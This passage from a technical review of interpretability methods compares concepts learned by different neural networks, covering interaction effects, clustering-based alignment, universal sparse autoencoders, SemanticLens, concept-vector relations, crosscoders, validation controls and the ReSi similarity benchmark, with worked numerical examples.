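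Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, found a similar problem with mined concepts. They trained a small network on handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s and compared an early version (94% accurate) with the final one (98%). NMF found three concepts in each, and the images with the most of each concept looked practically the same for both versions. The versions differed in the smaller, noisier amounts for images that the weaker one was unsure about. The experiment shows that comparing concepts by their top images can miss such differences. It is weaker evidence against a correlation over all images, which includes the uncertain cases, although a few hundred ambiguous digits may barely affect a correlation over thousands. Kondapaneni and colleagues also criticise RSVC itself, saying that concepts extracted separately from two networks overlap only partly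 and can be hard to interpret.

### Interactions between parts of the input

Some researchers define concepts through the output from the start. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, use the word for a set of input parts that have a joint effect on a network's output. To avoid confusion with concept vectors, such a set is called an interaction here. Let *v*(*T*) be the output when the analyst keeps only the parts in *T* and masks the rest. The strength of the interaction between the parts in a set *S* is

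*I*(*S*) = sum over all subsets *T* of *S* of (−1)^(|*S*| − |*T*|) × *v*(*T*),

where |*S*| is the number of parts in *S*. Suppose a network's score for "motorbike" is 0 with everything masked, 1 with only the headlight visible, 1 with only the front wheel, and 5 with both. The interaction between headlight and wheel is 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3, which is the part of the score that neither produces alone. The strengths of all interactions, including those of single parts, add up to the network's output.

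Like attributions, interactions need no matching step or choice of layer. They also measure use by definition, since an interaction that does not affect the output has a strength of 0.

Li and Zhang trained networks on tables, images and three-dimensional shapes, and compared pairs that differed in architecture or only in their initial weights. They counted an interaction in the second network as strong if it reached 5% of that network's strongest interaction. For the first network, they raised the cut-off from 5% to 30%. As they did so, the share of the first network's strong interactions that were also strong in the second rose from about 0.5 to as much as 0.95. For random sets of interactions of the same size, the share was usually below 0.05.

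Stronger interactions are therefore more likely to be shared, but the 5% cut-off produces part of this trend. Suppose the relative strength of every interaction varies by up to 10 percentage points between two networks. An interaction at 6% in the first network can fall below the cut-off in the second, while one at 30% cannot. The count also does not measure how much the strengths differ, so an interaction at 30% in one network and 6% in the other counts as fully shared.

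The random baseline is also easy to beat. Ten input parts have 1,024 subsets, so two random sets of 30 subsets would share about 3%. But if strong interactions tend to involve only one or two parts, there are just 55 candidates, and two random sets of 30 drawn from those would share about 55%. A baseline matched for the number of parts would show how much of the agreement depends on which parts interact rather than how many.

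Later work from the same line of research uses a stricter criterion. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) counts an interaction as generalisable only if it appears in every network compared. The result therefore depends on how many networks are compared. If each of four further networks independently contained 80% of the first network's interactions, all five would share only about 41% of them.

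*Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) extended the comparison to language models, using ten words or phrases from each prompt as the input parts. It compared Qwen2.5-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and Phi-4 with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Both pairs shared a large proportion of their interaction effects, and the proportion was highest for interactions of one or two parts. An interaction of one part is the effect of a single word or phrase on its own, so agreement there is weaker evidence of a common concept than agreement on a combination of several.

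They also measured how far a network's interactions carry over to new data by comparing it with a network of the same design trained on the test set. More than 70% of the effects of single parts appeared in both networks, but only about 33% of the effects of six-part interactions did. Two networks may therefore rely on much the same simple evidence but differ in their complex interactions because each has learned peculiarities of its own training data.

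## Do other ways of matching concepts give the same picture?

Mikriukov and colleagues concluded in 2023 that CNNs with different architectures learn similar concepts. Their evidence comes from thresholded maps and image scores for labelled concepts, and both have weaknesses that could raise or lower the measured agreement. Other researchers have matched concepts by grouping image patches, learning one list of concepts for several networks, describing each neuron with the help of another network, and comparing the angles between concept vectors. Similar findings from these methods would strengthen the 2023 conclusion, provided that the networks being compared differ in architecture.

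### Which patches belong together

*Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues, 2024) compared four vision transformers. One learned to classify labelled ImageNet photographs, and CLIP learned to match images with texts. The other two learned without labels. DINO learned to give consistent outputs for different views of the same photograph, and MAE learned to fill in missing parts of an image.

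In this method, a concept is a cluster of activations instead of a direction. The researchers ran a quarter of the ImageNet training photographs through each network and took one activation per photograph, averaged over a four-by-four patch of neighbouring positions, usually near the centre. They compressed each activation, a list of 768 numbers, with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together. They then clustered the results with HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions of any shape, so a concept can follow a curved surface that no single direction describes. HDBSCAN determines the number of concepts itself and gives each patch a score between 0 and 1 for every concept, roughly the probability that the patch belongs to it.

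Vielhaben and colleagues compare two networks using a generalised Rand index. The original index applies to clusters with sharp boundaries and is the fraction of pairs of items on which two clusterings agree, either by putting both items in the same cluster or by separating them. Suppose one network groups six patches as {a, b, c} and {d, e, f}, and another groups them as {a, b} and {c, d, e, f}. Of the 15 pairs, both networks put four together (ab, de, df and ef) and separate six, so the index is 10/15, or 0.67.

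For scores between 0 and 1, let *D*(*i*, *j*) be half the sum of the absolute differences between the concept scores of patches *i* and *j*. The alignment of two networks is then

1 − average over all pairs of |*D*₁(*i*, *j*) − *D*₂(*i*, *j*)|.

The published formula omits the division by two, but that division is needed to get the ordinary Rand index when clusters are sharp. The two networks can have different numbers of concepts, because the formula only compares how far apart each network places the same two patches.

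The same idea gives a distance between one concept in the first network, with scores *P*, and one in the second, with scores *Q*:

distance = average over all pairs of | |*P*(*i*) − *P*(*j*)| − |*Q*(*i*) − *Q*(*j*)| |.

The distances between all pairs of concepts add up to at least the overall distance between the networks, so they are not exact shares of it. The researchers used these distances to pair each concept in DINO's sixth layer with one in MAE's, choosing the pairing with the smallest total distance. The closest pairs included concepts for blurriness and zebra stripes. Pairs whose concepts were far apart included one for vertical textures and one for fountains and fog.

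This index needs no binarisation threshold, but its formula does not subtract the agreement expected by chance. If two networks each sort patches into two equal clusters at random, the index is about 0.5. With 100 equal clusters each, it is about 0.98, because both networks put almost every pair of patches in different clusters. Graded scores change these figures, so the chance level for the four transformers is hard to work out.

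The distance between single concepts also depends on how common they are. Two concepts that each cover 1% of the patches, with no overlap, have a distance of only 0.04. Two concepts that each cover half of the patches and agree on 90% of them have a distance of 0.18. A good match between common concepts can therefore look worse than no match between rare ones. Correlating *P* and *Q* would distinguish these cases and show whether one concept is the opposite of the other. The distance is 0 if *Q* equals 1 − *P* for every patch, because it uses only absolute differences.

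### Training and depth

In every pair of transformers, the earlier layers were more alike than the later ones. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that networks learn similar basic features and then diverge towards concepts that serve their training task. Using their method RSVC, Kondapaneni and colleagues also found the highest similarity in early layers. But clustering the same network twice with different starting conditions gave less consistent results in deeper layers, where the alignment of the two runs fell to around 0.84 for most models. Some of the decline in similarity between networks may therefore come from the clustering.

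DINO and MAE resembled each other more than they resembled CLIP or the supervised network. Vielhaben and colleagues also drew a map of each network's concepts, with similar concepts close together. At layer 6, the maps looked about equally well organised. At layer 11, dogs formed clear groups in CLIP, DINO and MAE, and DINO and MAE also grouped human body parts such as necks and legs. The supervised network's map was noticeably less organised by meaning. The researchers suggest that pushing similar classes apart may help a network avoid confusing them but make it less suited to learning other tasks.

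The claim that more supervision leads to less semantic structure is plausible, but it is based on only one network at each level of supervision and partly on how the maps look. CLIP was also trained on different images. The most striking difference appears in the supervised network from layer 8 onwards, where the researchers trust the clusters least because the activations were especially hard to compress and repeated clusterings agreed poorly.

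To check their definition of a concept, they tested how often a layer's most similar layer was one of its neighbours. On patches, this was true of 90% to 100% of layers, depending on the network. Ordinary round clusters did equally well for two of the four networks, so allowing curved shapes helped only modestly. It helped more for the summary token, a single vector that a transformer computes for the whole image.

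These findings suggest another explanation for the 2023 result. YOLOv5s, SSD and Faster R-CNN all learned to detect objects in the same photo collection, and this shared training may account for much of their agreement. The findings don't test whether different architectures learn similar concepts, because the four networks compared here all have the same architecture.

### One list of concepts for several networks

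RSVC and the overlap score both need a matching step because they extract each network's concepts separately. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) avoid this step by learning one list of concepts for three networks at once. (Crosscoders do something similar for one model before and after fine-tuning.) The paper uses the last layers of DinoV2 (a successor to DINO), SigLIP (trained on images paired with text) and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels (called ViT here).

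Each network has its own encoder, which turns an activation into amounts of 6,144 concepts, and its own decoder, which holds that network's vector for every concept. The concepts are numbered the same way in every network, but the vector for a given concept differs between networks. If a patch contains concept 12 in amount 3 and concept 80 in amount 1, each decoder estimates its network's activation by adding 3 times its vector for concept 12 to its vector for concept 80.

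One training step works as follows:

1. The program picks one of the three networks at random and takes a batch of its activations.
2. That network's encoder calculates the concept amounts and sets all but the largest few to zero.
3. All three decoders reconstruct their networks' activations for the same patches from these amounts.
4. The program adds up the three reconstruction errors and adjusts only the chosen network's encoder and decoder.

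The loss in step 4 is the sum over networks *j* of ‖*A*ⱼ − *Z D*ⱼ‖, where *Z* is the table of concept amounts from the chosen network, *A*ⱼ holds the activations of network *j*, and *D*ⱼ holds its concept vectors. An encoder can reduce this loss only by choosing amounts that also describe what the other two networks compute. Training on ImageNet took about three days on one graphics card.

### How many concepts do the three networks share?

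Thasarathan and colleagues first checked whether one network's concept amounts could reconstruct another's activations, using *R*², the share of the variation that a reconstruction captures. All values between networks were above 0, so one network's amounts held some information about another's activations, but each network reconstructed its own activations best. A positive *R*² is a low standard, since it only requires doing better than predicting the average activation every time.

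They then counted how often each concept fires, meaning that its amount exceeds a set value. If *p*ⱼ is network *j*'s share of all the firings of a concept, then

firing entropy = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + *p*₃ log *p*₃) / log 3.

This score is 1 if a concept fires equally often in all three networks and 0 if it fires in only one. More than 1,000 of the 6,144 concepts were at the top of the scale. A second group scored near 0.6, close to the 0.63 that a concept would score if it fired equally often in two networks and never in the third. Few concepts belonged to a single network.

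A concept can fire equally often in all three networks without firing on the same patches, so the researchers also calculated a co-fire proportion:

patches on which the concept fires in all three networks / patches on which it fires in this network.

The average proportion was 0.27 for DinoV2, 0.33 for ViT and 0.34 for SigLIP. For roughly the 100 most prominent concepts, it was between 0.5 and 0.8. The networks thus mostly detect these prominent concepts together, but detect many others together only some of the time.

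These averages look low partly because both of the other networks must recognise the concept. If each independently recognised a concept on 57% of a network's patches, both would recognise it on only about a third. Proportions for each pair of networks would be easier to compare with an overlap or ranking score. The count also depends on the firing threshold and on how many amounts the encoder keeps, because a concept counts as absent if its amount falls just outside the largest few.

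Thasarathan and colleagues also report that the most important concepts are the most widely shared. The correlation between a concept's number of shared firings and its "energy" was 0.63 over all concepts and 0.89 over those with at least 1,000 shared firings. Energy is the squared length of the concept's vector after it is multiplied by the concept's average amount. Some of the correlation is therefore built in, because a concept that fires twice as often at the same strength has twice the average amount, four times the energy, and more chances to fire in all networks at once. Energy also measures how much a concept contributes to rebuilding the activations, which can differ from its contribution to the output.

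Thasarathan and colleagues point out that the shared training objective favours common concepts. The small number of concepts found in only one network is therefore weak evidence that the networks have few private ones. When the researchers compared the shared list with one learned separately for each network, 38% of the concept vectors had a clear counterpart (a cosine above 0.5) for ViT, 26% for DinoV2 and 23% for SigLIP. Random vectors had none. The researchers take the unmatched vectors as a sign that joint training uncovers concepts that separate training misses. Some may also be unmatched because separately trained autoencoders can disagree even on the same network, so the right baseline would be the agreement between two such autoencoders.

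The concepts that fired only in DinoV2 included lines converging in the distance, tilted views and the corners of boxes. This fits DinoV2's training, which rewards consistency between different views of an image. The researchers also generated images that activate one concept as strongly as possible in each network. For simple shapes and textures, the patterns in DinoV2's images were much larger than those in the other networks' images. For "brown grass", some networks' images contained birds, although the concept saliency maps had marked only the grass.

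All three networks are vision transformers. Their shared core is good evidence that very different training can lead to some of the same concepts, but extending this finding to CNNs, such as the 2023 detectors, would require including CNNs in the joint training.

### Describing neurons with another network

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* compares different kinds of CNN. For each neuron, the researchers collect the images that activate it most, typically 30, and crop them to the relevant part. A separate large network then turns each crop into a vector, and the average of these vectors is the neuron's position in a shared semantic space.

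Let *M* and *N* be the sets of neuron vectors from two layers. The similarity from *M* to *N* is

*S*(*M* → *N*) = average, over the neurons in *M*, of the highest cosine with any neuron in *N*.

Suppose *M* has two neurons and *N* has three. The first neuron in *M* has cosines of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3 with the three neurons in *N*, and the second has cosines of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2. Then *S*(*M* → *N*) is the average of 0.9 and 0.7, which is 0.8. *S*(*N* → *M*) is the average of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, the highest cosine for each neuron in *N*, which is 0.63. The third neuron in *N* has no counterpart in *M*, and this lowers only *S*(*N* → *M*).

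The researchers compared several CNNs from two families, ResNet and VGG, all trained on ImageNet. The last feature layer of ResNet50 was more similar to VGG-16's than to the smaller ResNet34's, and VGG-16 was more similar to ResNet50 than to VGG-13. (The paper's heading for this passage suggests the reverse, but its text is explicit.) The last feature layers of VGG-16 and ResNet34 both have 512 channels, so a larger choice of channels to match does not explain why ResNet50 was closer to VGG-16.

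Training also affected how similar the networks were. Among four versions of ResNet50 with the same architecture, the one trained for only 90 passes through the data was generally the least similar to the others, which had trained for 300 or 600. In one comparison, the 90-pass network had a neuron for mop-like textures, which it used for both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat. A version trained for longer had a separate neuron for the Komondor.

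These results support the 2023 conclusion more directly than the transformer results do. However, all of these networks had to distinguish the same 1,000 classes, and their last layers contain many class-specific neurons. Two neurons whose strongest images all show Komondors get nearly the same vector, even if one responds to the coat and the other to the shape of the head. The 30 strongest images also leave out weaker responses, and the experiment with handwritten digits showed that networks can differ in those.

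Neurons without a clear concept can also raise the score. Suppose the vectors of any two unrelated images have a cosine of 0.2. If two neurons each respond to 30 unrelated images, averaging removes most of what is specific to each image, and the two averages have a cosine of 0.88, so the neurons look like a good match. If each neuron instead has a clear concept, and its 30 images have a cosine of 0.6 with one another, the averages of two unrelated neurons have a cosine of only 0.33. This inflation could affect VGG-16 in particular, since the researchers found that several of its neurons respond to more than one thing.

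The researchers already calculate each neuron's clarity, which is the average cosine between its example images. Clarity would be 0.2 for the confused neurons and 0.6 for the clear ones. Repeating the comparison with only the clearer neurons would show whether ResNet50 and VGG-16 still match.

### Relations among 1,036 concepts

Another way to compare networks is to check whether their concepts relate to one another in the same way, which doesn't require matching the networks' responses. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) did this for language models with 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as "admitting error" and "hiding error". Two language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of each pair, in five languages and ten genres. Each story for one side was matched with a story for the other side that had the same setting and characters.

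The researchers then ran the stories through other models, recorded the activations and used the difference between the two sides' mean activations as the concept vector. With so many stories, the vectors were very stable, and those computed from separate halves of the data had a cosine similarity of at least 0.994.

To compare models, the researchers calculated the cosine between every pair of concept vectors within each model. Each concept has a profile of 1,035 cosines, one for every other concept. For example, if "honesty" has cosines of 0.6, 0.1 and −0.4 with "modesty", "order" and "cruelty" in one model and 0.5, 0.2 and −0.3 in another, the Spearman correlation between the two sets of cosines is 1 because their order is the same.

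The median correlation between profiles was 0.987, averaged over the three pairs of models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gemma-2-9b-it). Ninety percent of the concepts had correlations above 0.967. Character traits and social skills such as "active listening" were the most consistent, at over 0.994, while "exact closed-form solution" was among the least consistent, at 0.868. Scherbakov and colleagues conclude that one of these models can be used in place of the others to answer broad questions about which concepts lie near each other.

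All the models were given the same stories, so shared vocabulary could explain part of this high correlation. Word counts alone were usually enough to distinguish the two sides of a pair, which means similar vocabulary could produce similar vectors in any model. Keyword matching is not the whole explanation, however. For ten pairs, the researchers replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side with neutral nouns and recalculated the vectors in Qwen3-8B. Eight of the ten kept a cosine of at least 0.94 with the original. A profile calculated from word counts would be a useful baseline for the 0.987 correlation.

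The profiles also reflect a few broad contrasts. In all three models, the largest contrast separates concepts like earning trust from concepts like exploitation, and accounts for nearly a quarter of the variation in the vectors. If two models share several such contrasts, most of their 1,035 cosines will fall in a similar order, even if a concept's closest neighbours differ between them. Counting how many of a concept's ten nearest neighbours the two models share would be a stricter test of whether they match.

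### Why agreement on relations is a different claim

The cosine between two concept vectors doesn't depend on any particular input. Two networks can therefore have identical cosines between concepts but detect each concept in different images or in different parts of an image. Suppose both have a layer with two channels, where "car" is (1, 0) and "road" is (0.6, 0.8), so the cosine between them is 0.6 in each network. If a photograph's activation is (4, 1) in network A and (1, 4) in network B, its cosine with "car" is 0.97 in A and 0.24 in B. If the activations for a second photograph are swapped, the two networks rank the photographs in opposite orders by their cosine with "car".

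Conversely, two networks can detect the same concepts equally strongly in every photograph even though the angles between their concept vectors differ. Suppose network A has the activation (*a*₁, *a*₂), with the vectors (1, 0) for "car" and (0, 1) for "road". Network B stores the same information as (*a*₁, *a*₁ + *a*₂), with the vectors (1, 0) for "car" and (−1, 1) for "road". The dot products with the activation are *a*₁ and *a*₂ in both networks, but the cosine between the two concept vectors is 0 in A and −0.71 in B.

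Relations are also a poor guide to how a model uses a concept. Scherbakov and colleagues listed the 20 words that each concept vector made most likely in the output. For the same concept in two models, the lists had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.028, or about one shared word. The overlap was well above the chance level of 0.001, but it was no higher for concepts with more consistent profiles.

Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, measured how well 44 models agree on the positions of concepts and on the relations between them. They rotated each pair of models' spaces to fit each other as closely as possible, then compared the position of each concept and the direction from one concept to another, such as from "cat" to "dog". The table gives the average cosines.

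| Models compared | Positions of concepts | Directions between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Two vision models | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Two language models | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| A vision model and a language model | 0.25 | 0.49 |

For untrained networks, the agreement on directions between individual inputs was close to zero, which shows that the agreement in trained networks comes from training and not from the architecture. Part of the gap between the two columns arises because Shang and colleagues restore each model's average activation before comparing positions. This shifts each model's zero point, which affects the positions but cancels out in the directions. All 25 vision models were transformers, though they covered three sizes and six kinds of training.

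The table below shows what each method requires for a match and how far its results support the claim that different architectures learn similar concepts.

| Method | What must match | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Concept-based alignment (Vielhaben and colleagues) | The same patches are close together or far apart in both networks | Does not test architecture. Networks of one design agree more in early layers than in late ones |
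| Universal sparse autoencoders (Thasarathan and colleagues) | The same numbered concept fires on the same patch | Partial support among vision transformers, with a shared core and many concepts detected together only sometimes |
| SemanticLens | The neurons' strongest images have similar content | Support for CNNs trained on the same classes, although unclear neurons may raise the score |
| Cosines between concept vectors (Scherbakov and colleagues) | Each concept has the same order of similarity to the others | Strong agreement on relations in three language models, but no evidence about where or when a concept appears |
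| Directions between concepts (Shang and colleagues) | The step from one concept to another points the same way after rotation | Fairly strong agreement on relations among vision transformers, and weaker agreement on positions |

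## How can a similarity measure itself be tested?

Mikriukov and colleagues present the ranking score as shaded grids in which layers at similar relative depth look most alike. That pattern is plausible, but something other than shared concepts could produce it, so it does not validate the measure. Early layers respond to small patches of an image and late layers to large ones, whether or not the network has been trained, so a score that reflected only patch size could show the same diagonal pattern. The masks behind the overlap score have a similar problem, because two masks that cover the same face look convincing even if something other than a shared concept produced them.

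Pixel saliency maps show that this worry is realistic. Kim and colleagues cite work in which networks with random weights produced maps similar to those of a trained network, and Arun and colleagues found the same for several methods on chest X-rays.

### Controls for the two measures

Two untrained networks have learned nothing, so any similarity between them comes from the images and the architectures. This similarity may be large, because a convolutional layer with random weights still preserves a photograph's layout and responds differently to a plain wall and a striped shirt. Two such networks could therefore have overlapping masks for the background of a portrait.

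For an upper reference point, the analyst can compare each network with a copy retrained from another seed, as with attributions. The score between copies is more realistic than a perfect match, which even the two copies of DINO in the RSVC experiments did not reach.

An analyst can use random concept vectors to test whether a high ranking score depends on the named concept. Any set of images produces a CAV, so the analyst can replace the examples of "head" with random photographs, using the same ones for both networks. If these random CAVs give a correlation of 0.6, a correlation of 0.7 for "head" is weak evidence of a shared concept. For the overlap score, the analyst can replace each mined vector with random positive weights. The resulting map mostly shows where the layer is active overall, and two networks may agree on that without sharing any particular concept.

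One shuffling test pairs one network's mask with the other network's mask for a different photograph, which shows how much of the overlap comes from layout the photographs share. This test is less useful for the ranking score, because it brings the expected correlation to 0 for any concept. A better test for the ranking score is to cut each test photograph into tiles and shuffle the tiles, which breaks up heads but keeps most colours and textures. If the correlation for "head" barely falls, the networks are probably both responding to something simpler than heads.

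The 2023 paper reports none of these controls. Its mismatched concept pairs are a partial baseline for the overlap score, but they come from trained networks given the same photograph.

A feasible test of both measures could reuse the paper's three detectors and its photographs:

1. Train a second copy of each detector from another seed, and keep an untrained copy of each. Detectors often start from a backbone already trained on ImageNet, so the new seed has to change the backbone's initial weights too.
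2. Choose the layers on half of the photographs and calculate all scores on the other half.
3. For the overlap score, mine five concepts per layer in every network, including the untrained ones. Use the pairing with the highest total overlap, and repeat the comparison at several thresholds and with swapped photographs.
4. For the ranking score, train CAVs for "head", "torso" and "legs", then for 100 sets of random photographs. Repeat the test with rearranged tiles.

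The pairing rule in step 3 must be the same for every pair of networks. Five concepts can be paired in 120 ways, and the best of these will score above average even if the concepts are unrelated. In step 4, the correlation for "head" has about a 1% probability of exceeding all 100 correlations for random sets by chance.

The analyst can then place a score between its two reference points:

(score − score of untrained networks) / (score of retrained copies − score of untrained networks)

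The matched concepts of YOLOv5s and SSD had an average overlap of 59.1. If untrained copies scored 35 and retrained copies 75, this would be 60% of the way from the untrained score to the retrained score. If untrained copies scored 55 instead, it would be only about 20% of the way. If trained and untrained networks scored the same, then even if the grids looked sensible, the measure would be useless for testing whether two networks had learned the same concepts.

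### Captions of known reliability

Controls show how a measure behaves when there is nothing to detect. To check whether it detects differences correctly, researchers need networks whose differences they already know.

Kim and colleagues used such networks in their caption experiment, where the TCAV scores agreed with the results of tests on images without captions. They built a CAV for the picture from each class's images, and a CAV for the caption from captioned images in which they had randomly shuffled all the pixels outside the caption.

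The study of pixel saliency maps used only the two extreme networks, one trained with correct captions and one with random ones. Each of the 50 participants judged one network in six tasks, covering three classes and two saliency methods. In each task they saw four images with their maps, then rated the importance of the picture and the caption on ten-point scales. If their success rate of 52% covers all 300 judgements, its margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so participants may have done slightly better with the maps than by guessing (50%), but not much better.

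Whenever one saliency method led people to the right answer, the other did not. Both networks relied mainly on the picture to recognize cabs, but people thought the caption mattered more than the picture in the network trained with correct captions, and saw no clear difference in the one trained with random captions. A saliency map can therefore mislead people even when it looks easy to read.

The known answer in this experiment is only approximate. High accuracy without captions shows that the network doesn't need them, but it may still use them when they are present. Putting the word "cucumber" on pictures of cabs would test this more directly, since the network would have to favour either the caption or the picture.

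The experiment is also a test of importance. Testing the overlap and ranking scores requires networks that differ in what they encode.

### Known differences between representations

In *Representational Difference Explanations*, Kondapaneni and colleagues create differences of this kind to test their method, RDX. RDX searches for groups of images that one network places close together and another places far apart.

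For each image, RDX ranks all the other images by their distance in network A, then does the same for network B. If image *j* has rank *r*ₐ from image *i* in A and rank *r*ᵦ in B, the difference is

*G* = tanh(γ × (*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ) / min(*r*ₐ, *r*ᵦ)).

The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, and γ sets how quickly it approaches those limits. If γ is 1, a pair with ranks of 500 and 600 gives −0.20, while a pair with ranks of 1 and 101 gives −1.00. The ranks differ by 100 in both cases, but the second difference is more important because the pair are near neighbours in one network and not in the other. RDX turns the values of *G* into weights that are highest for pairs closer together in A, clusters the images by these weights, and shows the user 9 to 25 images from each cluster.

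One test used two networks trained on handwritten digits, some of them upside down. The first network learned to give upside-down digits their usual labels, and the second learned new labels for them, so only the first should mix upright and upside-down digits. RDX showed groups of 6s, 7s and 9s in which the first network mixed the two orientations, but the groups found by NMF and k-means clustering were hard to interpret.

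In another test, the researchers compared an ordinary network with one modified to mix 4s and 9s. NMF and k-means each produced six groups of images, only one of which related to 4s and 9s. When they compared the modified network with another that mixed 3s and 5s, k-means again produced one relevant group and NMF produced none.

The digit tests depend on an expectation about what training does to a network. A test with bird photographs leaves less room for doubt because the researchers created the difference themselves. They took a model that describes each photograph by its scores for 112 named concepts, deleted the score for "spotted wing", and compared the shortened list of scores with the full list. RDX found birds with and without spotted wings that were close together only when the shortened list was used. A variant of NMF gave nearly identical groups for both lists, none of them related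 to spotted wings.

These results give reason to doubt the overlap score, which also begins by mining concepts with NMF. But they don't show that it would fail, because the researchers judged NMF by the images where each concept was strongest, not by the overlap of its saliency maps. The spotted-wing test also suggests that the ranking score could hide a change in one concept, because it averages the correlations for all of them. If the correlation for "spotted wing" fell to 0.5 and the other 111 stayed at 1, the average would still be 0.996.

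Kondapaneni and colleagues also score each method by the share of image pairs in a group that are closer together in A than in B. RDX scored higher than the older methods, but the comparison favours it because RDX selects images for exactly this property. They warn that two methods can score the same while selecting quite different images. The match with the planted differences is more convincing evidence, although the people who judged it knew what to look for.

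### Shared and exclusive features in a toy model

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, planted concepts in artificial data so they could count how many a method recovered. Much like a universal sparse autoencoder, a crosscoder learns one list of features for two models, and each feature has a separate vector in each model. But a crosscoder calculates the amount of each feature from both models' activations at once.

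To see whether a feature belongs mainly to model A, one compares the lengths of its two vectors:

relative norm = length in A / (length in A + length in B)

A fully shared feature has vectors of equal length, which give 0.5. Lengths of 9 and 1 give 0.9, and a feature that isn't used to reconstruct B gives 1. Ordinary crosscoders almost never reach 1, because training favors features that help to reconstruct both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserve some features for each model and prevent them from contributing to the other. They call this a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC).

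Their toy setup has 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in 256 dimensions. The two models share most of them, but 51 belong only to model A and 51 only to model B. An activation in model A is a sum of a few of A's concepts in random amounts, plus a little noise. Model B uses the same shared concepts after a random linear transformation and a shift, which imitates a different architecture. The researchers generated 800 million pairs of activations and counted a concept as recovered if some learned feature had a cosine above 0.8 with it, a threshold that random directions in 256 dimensions almost never reach.

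On average over five seeds, the DFC recovered a larger share of the exclusive concepts than either an ordinary crosscoder or a version that reserves features for shared concepts. Its advantage was greatest when the crosscoder had fewer features than concepts to learn, which the researchers consider the most realistic case. All versions learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, so stopping training early would make two models look more alike than they are.

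The DFC usually also produced more false positives, meaning supposedly exclusive features that matched a shared concept or no concept at all. Some of these can be unavoidable if the DFC reserves too many features. If it reserved 102 features for a model with only 51 exclusive concepts, at least half would have to be false positives, duplicates or unused. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept false positives because they want to find unknown and possibly dangerous behaviour, and a person can check a false alarm afterwards. But false positives would seriously bias an estimate of how much two networks share.

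The toy model is also an easy test, because it builds activations the way a crosscoder assumes, as sums of a few fixed directions. Real networks may not work like this. The researchers also used the DFC to compare two language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and found a feature in Qwen that controlled agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions. It appeared in all five training runs, which differed in seed or in the number of reserved features. A feature for American exceptionalism in Llama appeared in four of the five, and some narrower political features in only two or three. Most of the features that the DFC labelled exclusive corresponded to no meaningful difference in behaviour.

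A similar toy model could test the overlap score. An analyst could plant ten concepts, seven of them shared, at known positions in two artificial grids and count how many of the seven the score table pairs correctly. All the vectors would have to be non-negative, because NMF cannot handle the negative numbers that a random transformation produces.

### The ReSi benchmark

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest test so far. It applies 24 measures of representational similarity to 14 network architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (sets of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). Each measure takes two tables of activations for the same inputs and returns one number.

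There is no general answer to how similar two networks are, so the researchers define the right answer in two ways. One way uses the networks' predictions, in two tests. The researchers train ten copies of a network from different seeds, which gives 45 pairs. In the first test, they calculate the Spearman correlation between the measured similarity of each pair and its difference in accuracy. In the second, they replace the difference in accuracy with differences in the outputs for each input. A good measure should give lower similarity to pairs that behave more differently. However, a difference in behaviour may come from the final classifier instead of the representation.

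In four further tests, the right answer comes from how the researchers designed the comparison:

- *Label randomisation*: some networks learn the correct labels, and others learn partly or fully random ones.
- *Shortcuts*: the training data contain an artificial clue that gives away the label in all, some or none of the examples.
- *Augmentation*: the networks see different amounts of altered training data.
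- *Layer order*: within one network, neighbouring layers should be more alike than distant ones.

In the first three of these, each group contains five networks, and networks from the same group should be more alike than networks from different groups. The researchers sort all pairs from most to least similar and calculate the area under the precision-recall curve. The area is 1 if every same-group pair comes before every mixed pair, and close to the share of same-group pairs if the measure orders pairs at random. That share is 0.44 with two groups (20 of 45 pairs) and 0.17 with five (50 of 300), so a score of 0.5 is poor with two groups but fairly good with five.

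The table gives results for ResNet18 on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. CKA and RSA both compare the similarities between all pairs of images in one network with those in the other, but they calculate and compare these similarities differently. The neighbour Jaccard index compares the images closest to each image in the two networks. If these are a, b and c in one network and b, c and d in the other, the index is 2/4, because two of the four images are shared. Unit matching, which goes back to Li and colleagues, correlates each unit with its best match in the other network.

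| Test | CKA | RSA | Neighbour Jaccard | Unit matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | 0.36 | 0.06 | −0.11 | 0.27 |
| Output difference | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Label randomisation | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Shortcuts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Augmentation | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Layer order | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.11 |

No measure does best on every test. Unit matching tracks differences in output better than the other three measures but barely reflects the order of layers. The ranking also depends on the type of data. Across all tests, CKA ranked first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs, while the neighbour Jaccard index ranked first for images.

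The results for GraphSAGE, a graph neural network, show that a measure can produce a plausible grid of layers and still do poorly on another test. Three measures (PWCCA, GULP and the eigenspace overlap score) ordered its layers perfectly, with a correlation of 1.00. But all three scored only 0.43 at separating networks trained with different shortcuts, while half of the 24 measures tested scored 1.00.

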